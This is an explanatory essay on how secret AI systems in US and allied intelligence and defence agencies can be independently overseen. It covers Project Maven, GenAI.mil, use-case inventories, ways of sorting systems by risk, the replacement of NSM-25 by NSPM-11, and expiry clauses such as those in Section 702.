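# Independent oversight of secret AI in intelligence and defence

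## Why secret AI is hard to hold to account

Intelligence agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence to search imagery for targets, draft reports and do ordinary office work. Governments keep much of this use secret, so outsiders often cannot learn what data went into a system, how often it makes mistakes or what officials do with its output. There are presumably also systems outsiders have never heard of. Independent oversight means that someone who does not run such a system, or take orders from those who do, can check it, usually by seeing the secret information and keeping it confidential.

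### Classification, clearance and command

Classified information is information a government restricts by law because its release could harm national security. The United States grades it as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do, and its allies use similar scales. Cleared people have been vetted and authorised by the government to see material up to a given grade. To see a particular file, they also need a reason connected with their job (the "need to know") and, for the most sensitive work, separate permission for the programme. The Pentagon runs such work as Special Access Programs, each with its own list of admitted people. An inspector with a top secret clearance can therefore still lack access to a programme they need to inspect.

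In a memo, the Pentagon blamed outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying material for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The department is testing the use of AI to help manage the classification process.

Who is accountable for secret AI depends partly on whether an intelligence service or the armed forces use it. *AI and Expertise*, an essay on the CIA's website by an analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service that can collect and interpret what they cannot see for themselves. Armed forces act on what the service finds. In the United States, orders to fight run from the president through the secretary of defense to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters responsible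 for a region or a function. The CIA is outside that chain. Its director answers to the director of national intelligence and the president, and covert action, in which the government means to hide its own role, needs the president's written approval. In Britain, the foreign secretary answers for MI6, the home secretary for MI5, and the defence secretary for the armed forces. Some bodies belong to both defence and intelligence, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. The same AI tool can therefore be subject to two sets of rules and overseers, or fall into a gap between them.

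### What the systems do

The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to process more drone footage than its analysts could watch. Engineers train a vision model on images that people have labelled. Given a new image, the model marks a region and gives it a label, such as "vehicle", and a confidence score. Someone has to choose the minimum score for a detection to appear on an analyst's screen, and this seemingly technical choice partly determines who comes under suspicion. A low minimum shows the analyst many false alarms, while a high one hides real objects.

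Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines sensor data and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. In May 2024 the Pentagon was extending it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). An official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, which is about 340 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. That figure comes from the system's promoters, and it doesn't show how many of the targets the software proposed, how long a person looked at each, or how many were wrong, which are the things an overseer would most want to know.

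Intelligence agencies also use AI to write. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that AI "coworkers" would help analysts with basic tasks. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report produced with no human involvement. If an analyst picked the sources and checked the draft, the report was machine-assisted. If nobody did, the agency took a step that many readers of intelligence would want to know about. Readers outside the agency cannot find out which happened.

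The Pentagon also offers general chatbots through GenAI.mil, a platform it opened in December 2025 for a workforce of more than 3 million. The platform started with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Those models are authorised for sensitive but unclassified data, so much of the work is paperwork. Officials also plan to put frontier models (the most capable ones available) on the secret and top secret networks and into Special Access Programs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same article put the number of people who had used the platform at 1.7 million. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from an official. The two officials may have been counting different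 things. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the platform to write reports to Congress, which means that the people meant to supervise the department are receiving reports written with a chatbot.

### The double black box

The usual name for this problem is the "double black box", meaning AI that is hard to understand, inside agencies that are hard to see into. The name comes from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. She was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the Miller Center's page on her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*.

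The outer box, the secrecy around national security work, existed before AI. In an essay for Just Security, Deeks writes that Congress is thinly staffed and has limited expertise, and that courts largely defer to the executive on national security. Few cases reach a judge, and journalists depend on leaks. After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out, so they do not know whom to question. The executive's own lawyers therefore do much of the work of keeping operations lawful.

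AI makes the lawyers' job harder, as Deeks explains in *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from the book. A lawyer can ask an official why he thinks a building is a weapons store. It is much harder to establish which factors an algorithm weighed, or whether it learned a false pattern in training. The lawyer may also be unable to trace the training data, especially if a contractor assembled it, and so cannot tell whether the government collected some of it without a legally required warrant. Engineers gain influence because they decide what a system should prioritise and build those values in, often with no training in law or policy. When something goes wrong, the developer, the contractor, the commander and the operator can each blame another. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability", because outsiders already struggle to find out who acted, and now nobody has settled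 who is responsible for the machine's part in it.

Speed also makes oversight difficult. Deeks gives the example of cyber operations, where one country's autonomous tools could clash with another's and escalate to armed conflict without anyone having decided on it. A lawyer or committee that needs a day to consider a question could influence such a clash only if they were consulted when the tool was built.

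Human judgement is opaque too, which weakens the argument somewhat. Nobody can directly inspect an analyst's reasoning, and people invent reasons for decisions after making them. With software, a tester can at least run the same model on ten thousand images with known answers and count the mistakes. But the tester needs the model, the images and permission to use them, and in a classified programme the agency controls all of these. The model's opacity can therefore be partly reduced, and much of what prevents this is official secrecy. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives some reason to think that this secrecy can be reduced further too. Patel points to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a US court that sits in secret. Congress required the government to review the court's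 significant opinions for release, and the public has since learned from redacted versions how long-hidden programmes operate and whether agencies kept to the rules.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who learns that an object detector misses trucks under a certain netting will use that netting to hide them. Publishing a targeting system's error rates by terrain and weather would show enemies where and when to evade it. Agencies also have reason to limit what their own staff know, since foreign services recruit insiders and leakers may release documents without understanding the harm this could do.

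However, a hidden weakness is useful only until someone else finds it. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against mass surveillance, gave Congress the example of EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a software flaw. The NSA kept it for spying rather than have the flaw fixed, and hostile actors later used it. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) argued that AI makes such flaws easier to find, so a secret flaw stays useful for less time. His argument concerns software bugs, but the same reasoning probably applies to an AI model's blind spots when an adversary can buy a similar model and probe it.

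Another, less obvious defence of secrecy is that it protects experiments. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who must approve it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a device would be worth 10 if a pilot study goes well, which has a 30% chance of happening. Whoever approves deployment suffers a political loss of 4, and whoever authorises the pilot suffers a loss of 2.5. If the researcher asks openly, the manager expects 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8 from the pilot, less than the 2.5 he would lose, and refuses. If she runs the pilot in secret, she takes the 2.5 loss herself, but the manager approves deployment if the results are good, and she bears only a bystander's share of that loss, say a quarter. She expects 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 2.7, more than the 2.5 she would lose, so she runs the pilot that the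 manager would have refused.

If the manager looks into what she is doing, he has to shut it down and gets nothing. If he does not look, he expects 1.8 minus a quarter of 2.5, or about 1.2. So he prefers not to look, even when looking is free and would show him everything. Joseph and Poznansky call this "don't ask, don't tell". If they are right, a senior official's ignorance of a secret programme may be deliberate, and supervision from inside the agency will tend to fail where the work is most controversial.

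One of the two Cold War programmes used to test this idea is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, authorised a chemist, Sidney Gottlieb, to run it with $300,000 outside normal financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. After one of them, an Army employee named Frank Olson, died, Dulles criticised Gottlieb in a letter but did not formally reprimand him, and the experiments continued. Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to use in operations. He later destroyed the files on a spoken order from Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, which hampered investigators.

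CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, was a success. It began as a classified Air Force project whose details Congress knew and approved. The Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, thought the technology unproven and barred even mock-ups without his consent. The project's backers then planned to cancel it publicly as a cover story and restart it covertly under the CIA, and the satellite flew.

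The two cases are limited evidence because Joseph and Poznansky chose them to illustrate their model. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also changed American minds about satellites regardless of secrecy, and they treat what followed as effectively a separate case. The Air Force phase shows that a project can stay hidden from Moscow while Congress knows about it. By their account, secrecy helps most at the pilot stage. Maven has 100,000 users, has been used in a war and left that stage some time ago, so the need to shelter experiments is a poor reason for keeping overseers away from it.

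Secrecy can damage policy as well as people. Deeks cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two US destroyers. She argues that Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such an open-ended authorisation to use force if more officials and legislators had known the truth. Today, a similar error need not involve a lie. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that a false report about a Chinese ship, produced with AI, led US forces to start planning a response in spring 2026.

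### Four parts of accountability

Accountability has four parts, and some can exist without the others. Someone outside the agency must know that a system exists and broadly what it does. That person must be able to ask questions and get true answers, and must have enough expertise and evidence to judge whether the system's use was lawful and sensible. Someone must also be able to impose a consequence, such as stopping the programme, cutting its funding or disciplining those responsible.

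Institutions often have only some of these. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has plenty of expertise, but in 2001 one of its senior officials said it had no access to certain CIA accounts and had not actively audited the agency since the early 1960s. The surveillance court can impose a consequence by refusing an application, but it lacked accurate information when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how NSA tools worked and misdescribed them to the judges. With MKULTRA, judgement came years late and the consequences were uneven. Victims' families could pursue Gottlieb in court, but Helms escaped because nobody alleged that he had taken a direct part in the drugging.

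AI causes the most difficulty with the middle two. A committee may know that Maven exists and control its budget, but still not know what to ask about a confidence threshold or how to tell a good answer from one that is merely reassuring.

### Why fixed rules age

Adaptive governance means rules and oversight designed to be revised, on fixed dates or when set events occur, as technology and evidence change. The case for it is that AI changes quickly. Guariglia told Congress that a model at the frontier today will probably not be there in a couple of months. Early in the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the Defense Department used generative AI; by September 2026 the figure was 1.7 million. That same month, the department was preparing to fast-track the move of all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified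 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A safety approval from the spring would then describe a product that analysts no longer had. The rules are changing too. President Biden's memorandum on national security AI dates from October 2024, and a new presidential memorandum followed in June 2026.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, and would take "smart risks" and "course correct" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Somebody has to notice an error before the agency can correct it, but in Joseph and Poznansky's model, managers have an incentive not to notice.

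A loosely worded rule can last longer. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that no new model will make obsolete. But as Patel points out, the directive does not define "appropriate" or name anyone who should. A precise rule, such as a maximum error rate on a named test, gives an inspector something to check but may be useless within a year. Scheduled revision is meant to keep precise rules current, but officials can use a review date to loosen a rule as easily as to tighten it. Deeks observes that only the executive has so far set substantive rules for its own national security AI.

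## Listing the systems and sorting them by risk

Oversight starts with a use-case inventory, a list of the specific purposes for which an agency uses AI, because inspectors cannot request test results for a system they do not know exists. The inventory covers uses as well as software because the same image model might count trucks for a logistics office and identify vehicles for a strike, and the second use needs far more scrutiny. Overseers can use the inventory to choose what to inspect, and can compare it with contracts and budgets to find what the agency left out.

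A useful entry has at least seven items. The table compares them with the form that American civilian agencies fill in. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, published the form in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

| Item | Why an overseer needs it | What the civilian form collects |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To judge whether the use is lawful and how risky it is | The problem to solve and the expected benefits |
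| Owner | To know who must answer questions | Agency, bureau and an email address |
| Supplier | To know who else can change the model | The vendor's name |
| Data | To check its origin and whether it suits the task | A description of training and evaluation data |
| Who acts on the output | To trace an error to its consequences | A description of the output only |
| Test record | To see measured error rates | Whether testing took place, for deployed high-impact uses |
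| Date of last change | To know whether the tests still apply | The start date only |

The form is weakest on the last three items, which matter most when outsiders cannot try the system themselves. An agency can truthfully report that it tested a model even if the model did badly.

An essay on Just Security, written before President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security AI (NSM-25), proposed a fuller inventory entry for secret systems. It would include what an agency designed the system for, what that agency and others actually use it for, how staff interact with it, and why the agency calls it a national security system. The agency's reasons matter because the label decides which rules apply.

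### How national security falls outside general AI law

General AI rules mostly exclude national security, but they draw the line in different places. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity does the work, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service is exempt too. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use, the Act still covers a police force's use of an intelligence service's face-matching software to investigate burglaries.

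The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a human rights treaty, excludes national defence but lets governments choose whether to apply it to their intelligence services. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

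Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Departments can withhold some or all of a record for national security reasons, broadly in line with freedom of information law.

The American civilian rules are in memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They do not cover AI that forms part of a "National Security System", which by statute includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, but not routine business such as payroll. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies also do not have to file an inventory of their AI uses. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards for high-impact AI as well, even on ordinary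 office systems, though OMB encourages them to follow these. The Defense Department must follow the safeguards for AI outside national security systems and report any waiver of them, even though it does not have to list the uses.

The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) points out that these boundaries are porous because civilian and military users often share the same technology. The Just Security essay called the American definition extremely broad and its limits unclear, especially for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, whose work spans policing, immigration and intelligence. Such an agency has an incentive to choose the label that carries fewer duties. The essay proposed that OMB review these choices for unclassified systems, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for classified intelligence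 systems and the Pentagon for classified military ones. The Pentagon's review would be a weak check because it would be reviewing its own labels.

### The American categories of 2024

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied NSM-25 and covered the systems that the civilian rules left out. It prohibited nine uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, making the final decision on an asylum claim, and removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

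Some of the other prohibitions only set conditions on use. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could issue analysis based solely on AI output if it warned readers. The CIA's first AI-generated report would have needed such a warning if no person had contributed to it. Two other bans applied only to "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people, which the law already forbade.

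The framework's next category below prohibited uses was high-impact uses, in which AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Agencies had to presume that certain uses were high-impact, including classifying someone as a suspected terrorist where this could affect their liberty or job, identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. A separate Pentagon directive covered AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

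Each agency had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory, but only of its high-impact AI uses. Because officials sorted uses by risk before listing them, a use they wrongly judged to be low-risk never reached the list, where someone might have caught the mistake. Listing every use before sorting would avoid this but make the list much longer. The framework also required public reports on how many times agencies had waived the safeguards, but without a public count of high-impact systems, readers could not tell whether that number was high.

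These categories lapsed in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, but it doesn't list high-impact uses or require an inventory. Four days after the signing, the privacy group EPIC objected to the lack of a replacement in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), though the memorandum had ordered a governance policy within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September. By early December the government had apparently not published the policy, though it may have issued one privately.

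The memorandum required the policy to be consistent with the civilian rules where appropriate. If it is, a use will count as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision.

### Three ways to sort

Officials can sort systems by purpose, by effect on people, or by how much a human can still correct, and the results differ. Suppose an intelligence service has three systems. The first translates intercepted messages for analysts who cannot read the language. The second marks vehicles in drone video as possible targets, and an analyst has ten minutes to check each one against another sensor. The third scores a country's residents on their travel, phone records and social media posts, and sends the names of those with the highest scores to a surveillance team.

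Sorting by purpose means matching each use to a list of activities. It is quick, and officials can do it before a system runs. Target recognition ranks highest and translation lowest. The third system's rank depends on who writes its entry, because the same work could be described as "selecting residents for surveillance", which sounds high-risk, or "prioritising leads", which sounds like office work. The FBI's Threat Intake Processing System is a real parallel. It uses AI to score tips from the public, but according to the Just Security essay, the bureau's privacy assessment of the system did not mention AI.

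An official who sorts systems by effect has to work out what a wrong output would do to someone. An error by the target model could get people killed, and one by the scoring tool could deprive people of their privacy and perhaps their liberty. Translation moves up the ranking, because a mistranslated joke could be the main reason for an arrest. The phrase "principal basis" is a problem, because an official can nearly always say that the analyst's judgement was the real basis and the AI only one input.

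The third method ranks systems by whether anyone can notice a mistake and undo it before it does harm. The scoring tool ranks worst because the people it flags never find out and so cannot object, and a surveillance team that finds nothing may decide that the suspect is being careful. An analyst who cannot read the original will not spot a bad translation, but a linguist can check it later if the service keeps the message. The target model does surprisingly well if the analyst gets the full ten minutes. If a commander cuts that to thirty seconds, the same software drops to the bottom of the ranking.

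| System | Risk by purpose | Risk by effect on people | Risk by room for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation tool | Low | High where someone acts mainly on the translation | Medium, if the service keeps the original |
| Target-recognition model | High | Very high | Medium with ten minutes to check, very high with thirty seconds |
| Tool that flags residents | High or low, depending on the wording | High | Very high |

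The 2024 framework mixed the three methods. Most of its examples were activities, its general definition was based on effects, and a few entries depended on human control, such as malicious software that rewrites itself without oversight. Sorting by room for correction is probably the easiest method to abuse, because almost any agency can point to a person who is nominally in charge. A safer rule would set the risk level by effect, raise it where mistakes are hard to correct, and never lower it because a human reviews the output. But many systems would then rank as high-risk, including some translation tools, and a small oversight staff could not examine them all closely.

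### How lists go wrong

The most obvious way an inventory can fail is by leaving systems out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the Pentagon's first AI inventory excluded classified activities. Officials promised to deal with this in later phases. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 use cases, according to a figure its officials gave GAO for another audit, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* and published that October. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* put the 2025 civilian inventory at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies. The Pentagon's total is only about a tenth of that, despite its size and "AI first" strategy, probably because it counts in bigger units, leaves systems out, or both.

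Civilian experience suggests that even public lists are unreliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. Some entries omitted the system's stage of development, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found duplicate entries and empty fields. Totals can also change when use does not. For example, the Energy Department and NASA reported fewer uses in 2024 because of a clarified definition of research and development.

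Entries can also disappear from inventories. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can match faces, was in the 2023 inventory but missing from the Justice Department's 2024 list. OMB now requires agencies to list a discontinued use as "retired" for one year, although they may still remove uses that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion. A reporter could spot the missing FBI entry because both lists were public. Mistakes in a secret inventory will probably last longer because far fewer people read it.

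Even a complete list can hide several different uses of a system inside one entry. GAO's example of a Pentagon use case is Maven, which several commands share. If Maven has a single entry, an overseer cannot tell which commands use it to choose targets and which use it to follow shipping. The White House (2024) anticipated this problem in NSM-25, expecting shared, multi-purpose AI to replace many single-purpose tools. The Just Security essay describes agencies already skipping privacy notices for new capabilities on the theory that earlier notices cover them. One remedy is to require a separate entry whenever different people act on the output or a mistake would have different consequences.

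General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly because nobody fixes their purpose in advance. According to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*, a Pentagon official said of GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, that "we just put it in front of them" and then studied what people used it for. OMB lets civilian agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, but they must still list any high-impact use separately. Collective reporting is sensible for meeting notes, but an analyst could paste a list of names into the same chatbot and ask which ones look suspicious, which would recreate the scoring tool without anyone buying or approving one. The agency would find out only by sampling what staff type, so it should record in the chatbot's entry who reads the logs and which kinds of request need their own entry.

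A model can change after officials have listed it. The civilian form has no field for the model version, and agencies must update their inventories only once a year, though OMB encourages more frequent updates. An entry written when GenAI.mil opened would have named one supplier, and any test results attached to it would not have covered the ChatGPT and Grok models added later. To keep an entry accurate, the owner has to record each change of model, data or users as it happens and check whether the old tests and risk level still apply.

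## Writing rules that are revised on a schedule

An agency can record every change of model in its inventory and still apply rules written for the old one. Someone also has to revise the rules, and it matters who controls the revision.

### Ways to reopen a rule

The simplest method is a fixed review date. It makes officials re-examine a rule even if nobody has complained about it, but AI can change a lot between yearly reviews. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, predicts that any new policy could be outdated within six months. If he is right, a rule reviewed once a year could be out of date for at least half of that year.

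An event trigger reopens a rule when a specified event occurs, whatever the date. The event might be a new model, a second command starting to use the tool, or an error count passing a set level. The Pentagon's plan to move its classified work off Anthropic's models by October 2026 would have set off such a trigger. But someone has to notice and record the event, and an agency that keeps its own error log can keep the recorded count below the set level.

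An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. An agency that loses a power to collect data this way has to argue for it again, but it only has to wait for a safeguard to lapse.

A time-limited waiver lets an agency skip a requirement, for example when a war starts before testing ends. Repeated renewals can make the waiver permanent, unless the rule caps them or requires each one to be approved by someone who might refuse.

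The last method is a pilot with an exit test, a result fixed in advance that decides whether the trial continues. Suppose an intelligence service tries a translation tool for six months, having decided to drop it if linguists find serious errors in more than 10 of 500 sampled messages, or 2%. They find 14. The tool's sponsors could fairly blame bad luck, because a tool with a true error rate of exactly 2% would do that badly about one time in eight. The service should decide before the trial whether to keep the tool if chance could explain a failing result, since afterwards the people who want the tool will claim the benefit of the doubt. The Pentagon's trial of AI for classification work, which Lawrence reported in October 2026, needs such a test because the tool could hide more from overseers by classifying too much, or expose secrets by classifying too little.

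| Method | Who can start a revision | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | Nobody needs to, since the date does it | Usually the official who owns the rule |
| Event trigger | Whoever records the event, which could be an inspector | The rule's owner, unless the rule names someone else |
| Expiry clause in a statute | Nobody needs to, since the law lapses | The legislature, if the law is to continue |
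| Time-limited waiver | The unit that wants relief | A senior official, usually in the same department |
| Pilot with an exit test | The project's sponsor | Whoever set the test, ideally outside the sponsor's chain of command |

In four of the five rows, the agency can usually keep the whole decision to itself. The American rules on military and intelligence AI have mostly worked that way.

### American rules from 2012 to 2026

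The oldest of these rules is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it, though the deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon replaced the first version in January 2023 and said one reason was its own requirement to reissue directives within certain periods, so the policy was already on a schedule for revision, though a slow one.

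In February 2020 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, adopted five principles for all military AI, after an advisory board of outsiders had consulted on them for more than a year. They required AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant, among other things, that people could switch off a system that behaved in ways they had not intended. Principles this broad rarely need updating, but breaches of them are hard to prove. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a Government Accountability Office audit in which officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

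President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, tried to combine lasting policy with details that officials could change without a new presidential memorandum. The lists of prohibited and high-impact uses were in a separate framework, which a committee of deputy department heads at the National Security Council approved and was to review periodically. This was a sensible way to keep precise rules current, but it also meant that the rules had no support outside the executive.

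The Pentagon changed direction with its AI strategy of January 2026, in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force and ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The strategy also set up a standing board to revise rules by removing them, with power to waive requirements that did not come from statute.

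NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, eliminated the lists a little over 19 months after Biden signed NSM-25. The committee meant to review the lists had not publicly found them inadequate.

### The timetable in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review of the directive every year after that. This shortened the interval from about ten years, under the Pentagon's existing rule on reissuing directives, to one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, less accurately calls the annual review the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Heads of other national security agencies must also review their AI guidance every year.

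The governance policy that might replace the 2024 framework was due on the same day, as were a classified annex on sensitive matters and a plan for computing facilities that would include a test range for national security AI. The White House set a later deadline of 120 days, or 3 October, for other tasks, including faster buying procedures, a training curriculum, a joint strategy for managing AI risk, and standard methods for testing and verifying AI.

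By early December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version of Directive 3000.09. As with the governance policy, officials may have finished it and kept it internal. It is unclear which other deadlines they met. The annex is secret by design, and the memorandum mentions publication only for the risk strategy and, "where appropriate", the testing methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a late document from a secret one, which makes deadlines much less useful for holding officials to account. Officials could solve this with almost no loss of secrecy by publishing a short notice that a document exists, with its date and the name of the official who signed it.

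The memorandum's one-year waivers let an agency keep a supplier whose contract it would otherwise have to end for repeatedly acting against the memorandum's policies. They do not apply to Directive 3000.09. The agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't say whether the agency head can grant a second waiver when the first runs out, and it does not require anyone to tell Congress.

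Congress has addressed waivers of the weapons directive separately. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section written for the annual defence act, adds a notification duty to permanent US military law. Such a duty still lets the Pentagon grant waivers but makes it harder to grant them unnoticed.

The 90-day limit drew an objection within a week. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he had asked what specific measures the department was taking to reduce unintended harm. About a week later he told NOTUS that he had not had a reply. Ninety days is enough to redraft a document of this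 length but probably too short to test how crews would behave under new rules, and the memorandum did not require such tests.

### What NSPM-11 changed

Specialists disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Nguyen and Horowitz assess it separately for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official under Biden, finds more continuity than change. Both presidents made human commanders accountable for AI, and he thinks an update to the directive was coming anyway. He worries more about who will carry out the policy. He thinks an accountability system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that others will trust this White House to do so.

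Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He cites its requirements that systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the test range and evaluation methods meant to check this. He accepts that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. His case therefore depends largely on documents that were due in September and October.

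EPIC argues that NSPM-11 removed protections because it did not replace the 2024 framework's lists and minimum practices. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, since constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too. That wording could matter a good deal for a tool that scores everyone living in a country.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the same memorandum as a move towards restraint. He differs from EPIC largely because he compares the memorandum with Trump's hands-off policy of 2025, while EPIC compares it with NSM-25. Horowitz mainly compares the principles in the two memoranda, and he seems to be right about those.

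EPIC has the stronger case, though, on what an overseer can check. Under the 2024 framework, an inspector could ask whether an agency had put a particular system on its high-impact list and done the required tests. Under NSPM-11, the inspector can ask whether surveillance was "unauthorized or unlawful", but answering that requires a legal judgement about facts the agency controls. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the civil liberties language strong but notes that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce it. The governance policy could restore some of these checks, if it exists and resembles the civilian rules.

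### Rules that need a vote

A president can replace a memorandum within hours, but changing a statute requires the legislature to act. An expiry date in the statute can force legislators to do so.

The best-known American example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 with an expiry date. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. When Americans write to those targets, the government collects their messages as well, and the FBI can search the results for an American's name.

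Congress first renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012, for five years and without significant changes. In January 2018 it added six more years and required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal investigations. Legislators could not agree on terms before the next deadline, at the end of 2023, so they used the annual defence act to extend the law until April 2024. That month, an amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for Americans' communications failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The House then passed the renewal by 273 to 147 and the Senate by 60 to 34. It extended the law for two years, the shortest full renewal up to then, and set the next deadline for April 2026.

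The 2024 act restricted FBI searches solely for evidence of ordinary crime, but it widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. The deadline probably helped bring about the FBI limits, because the government needed votes and its critics could ask for concessions in return. Critics of NSPM-11 lack that leverage because the memorandum sets no expiry date for any use of AI.

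Expiry was also a weak threat. Shortly before the April 2024 deadline, the surveillance court approved another year of collection, and the law allowed existing approvals to run their course, so collection could have continued into 2025 even if Congress had let Section 702 lapse. An expiry date does guarantee a debate, but the agency usually has the advantage in it, partly because few legislators want to be blamed for ending an intelligence programme just before an attack.

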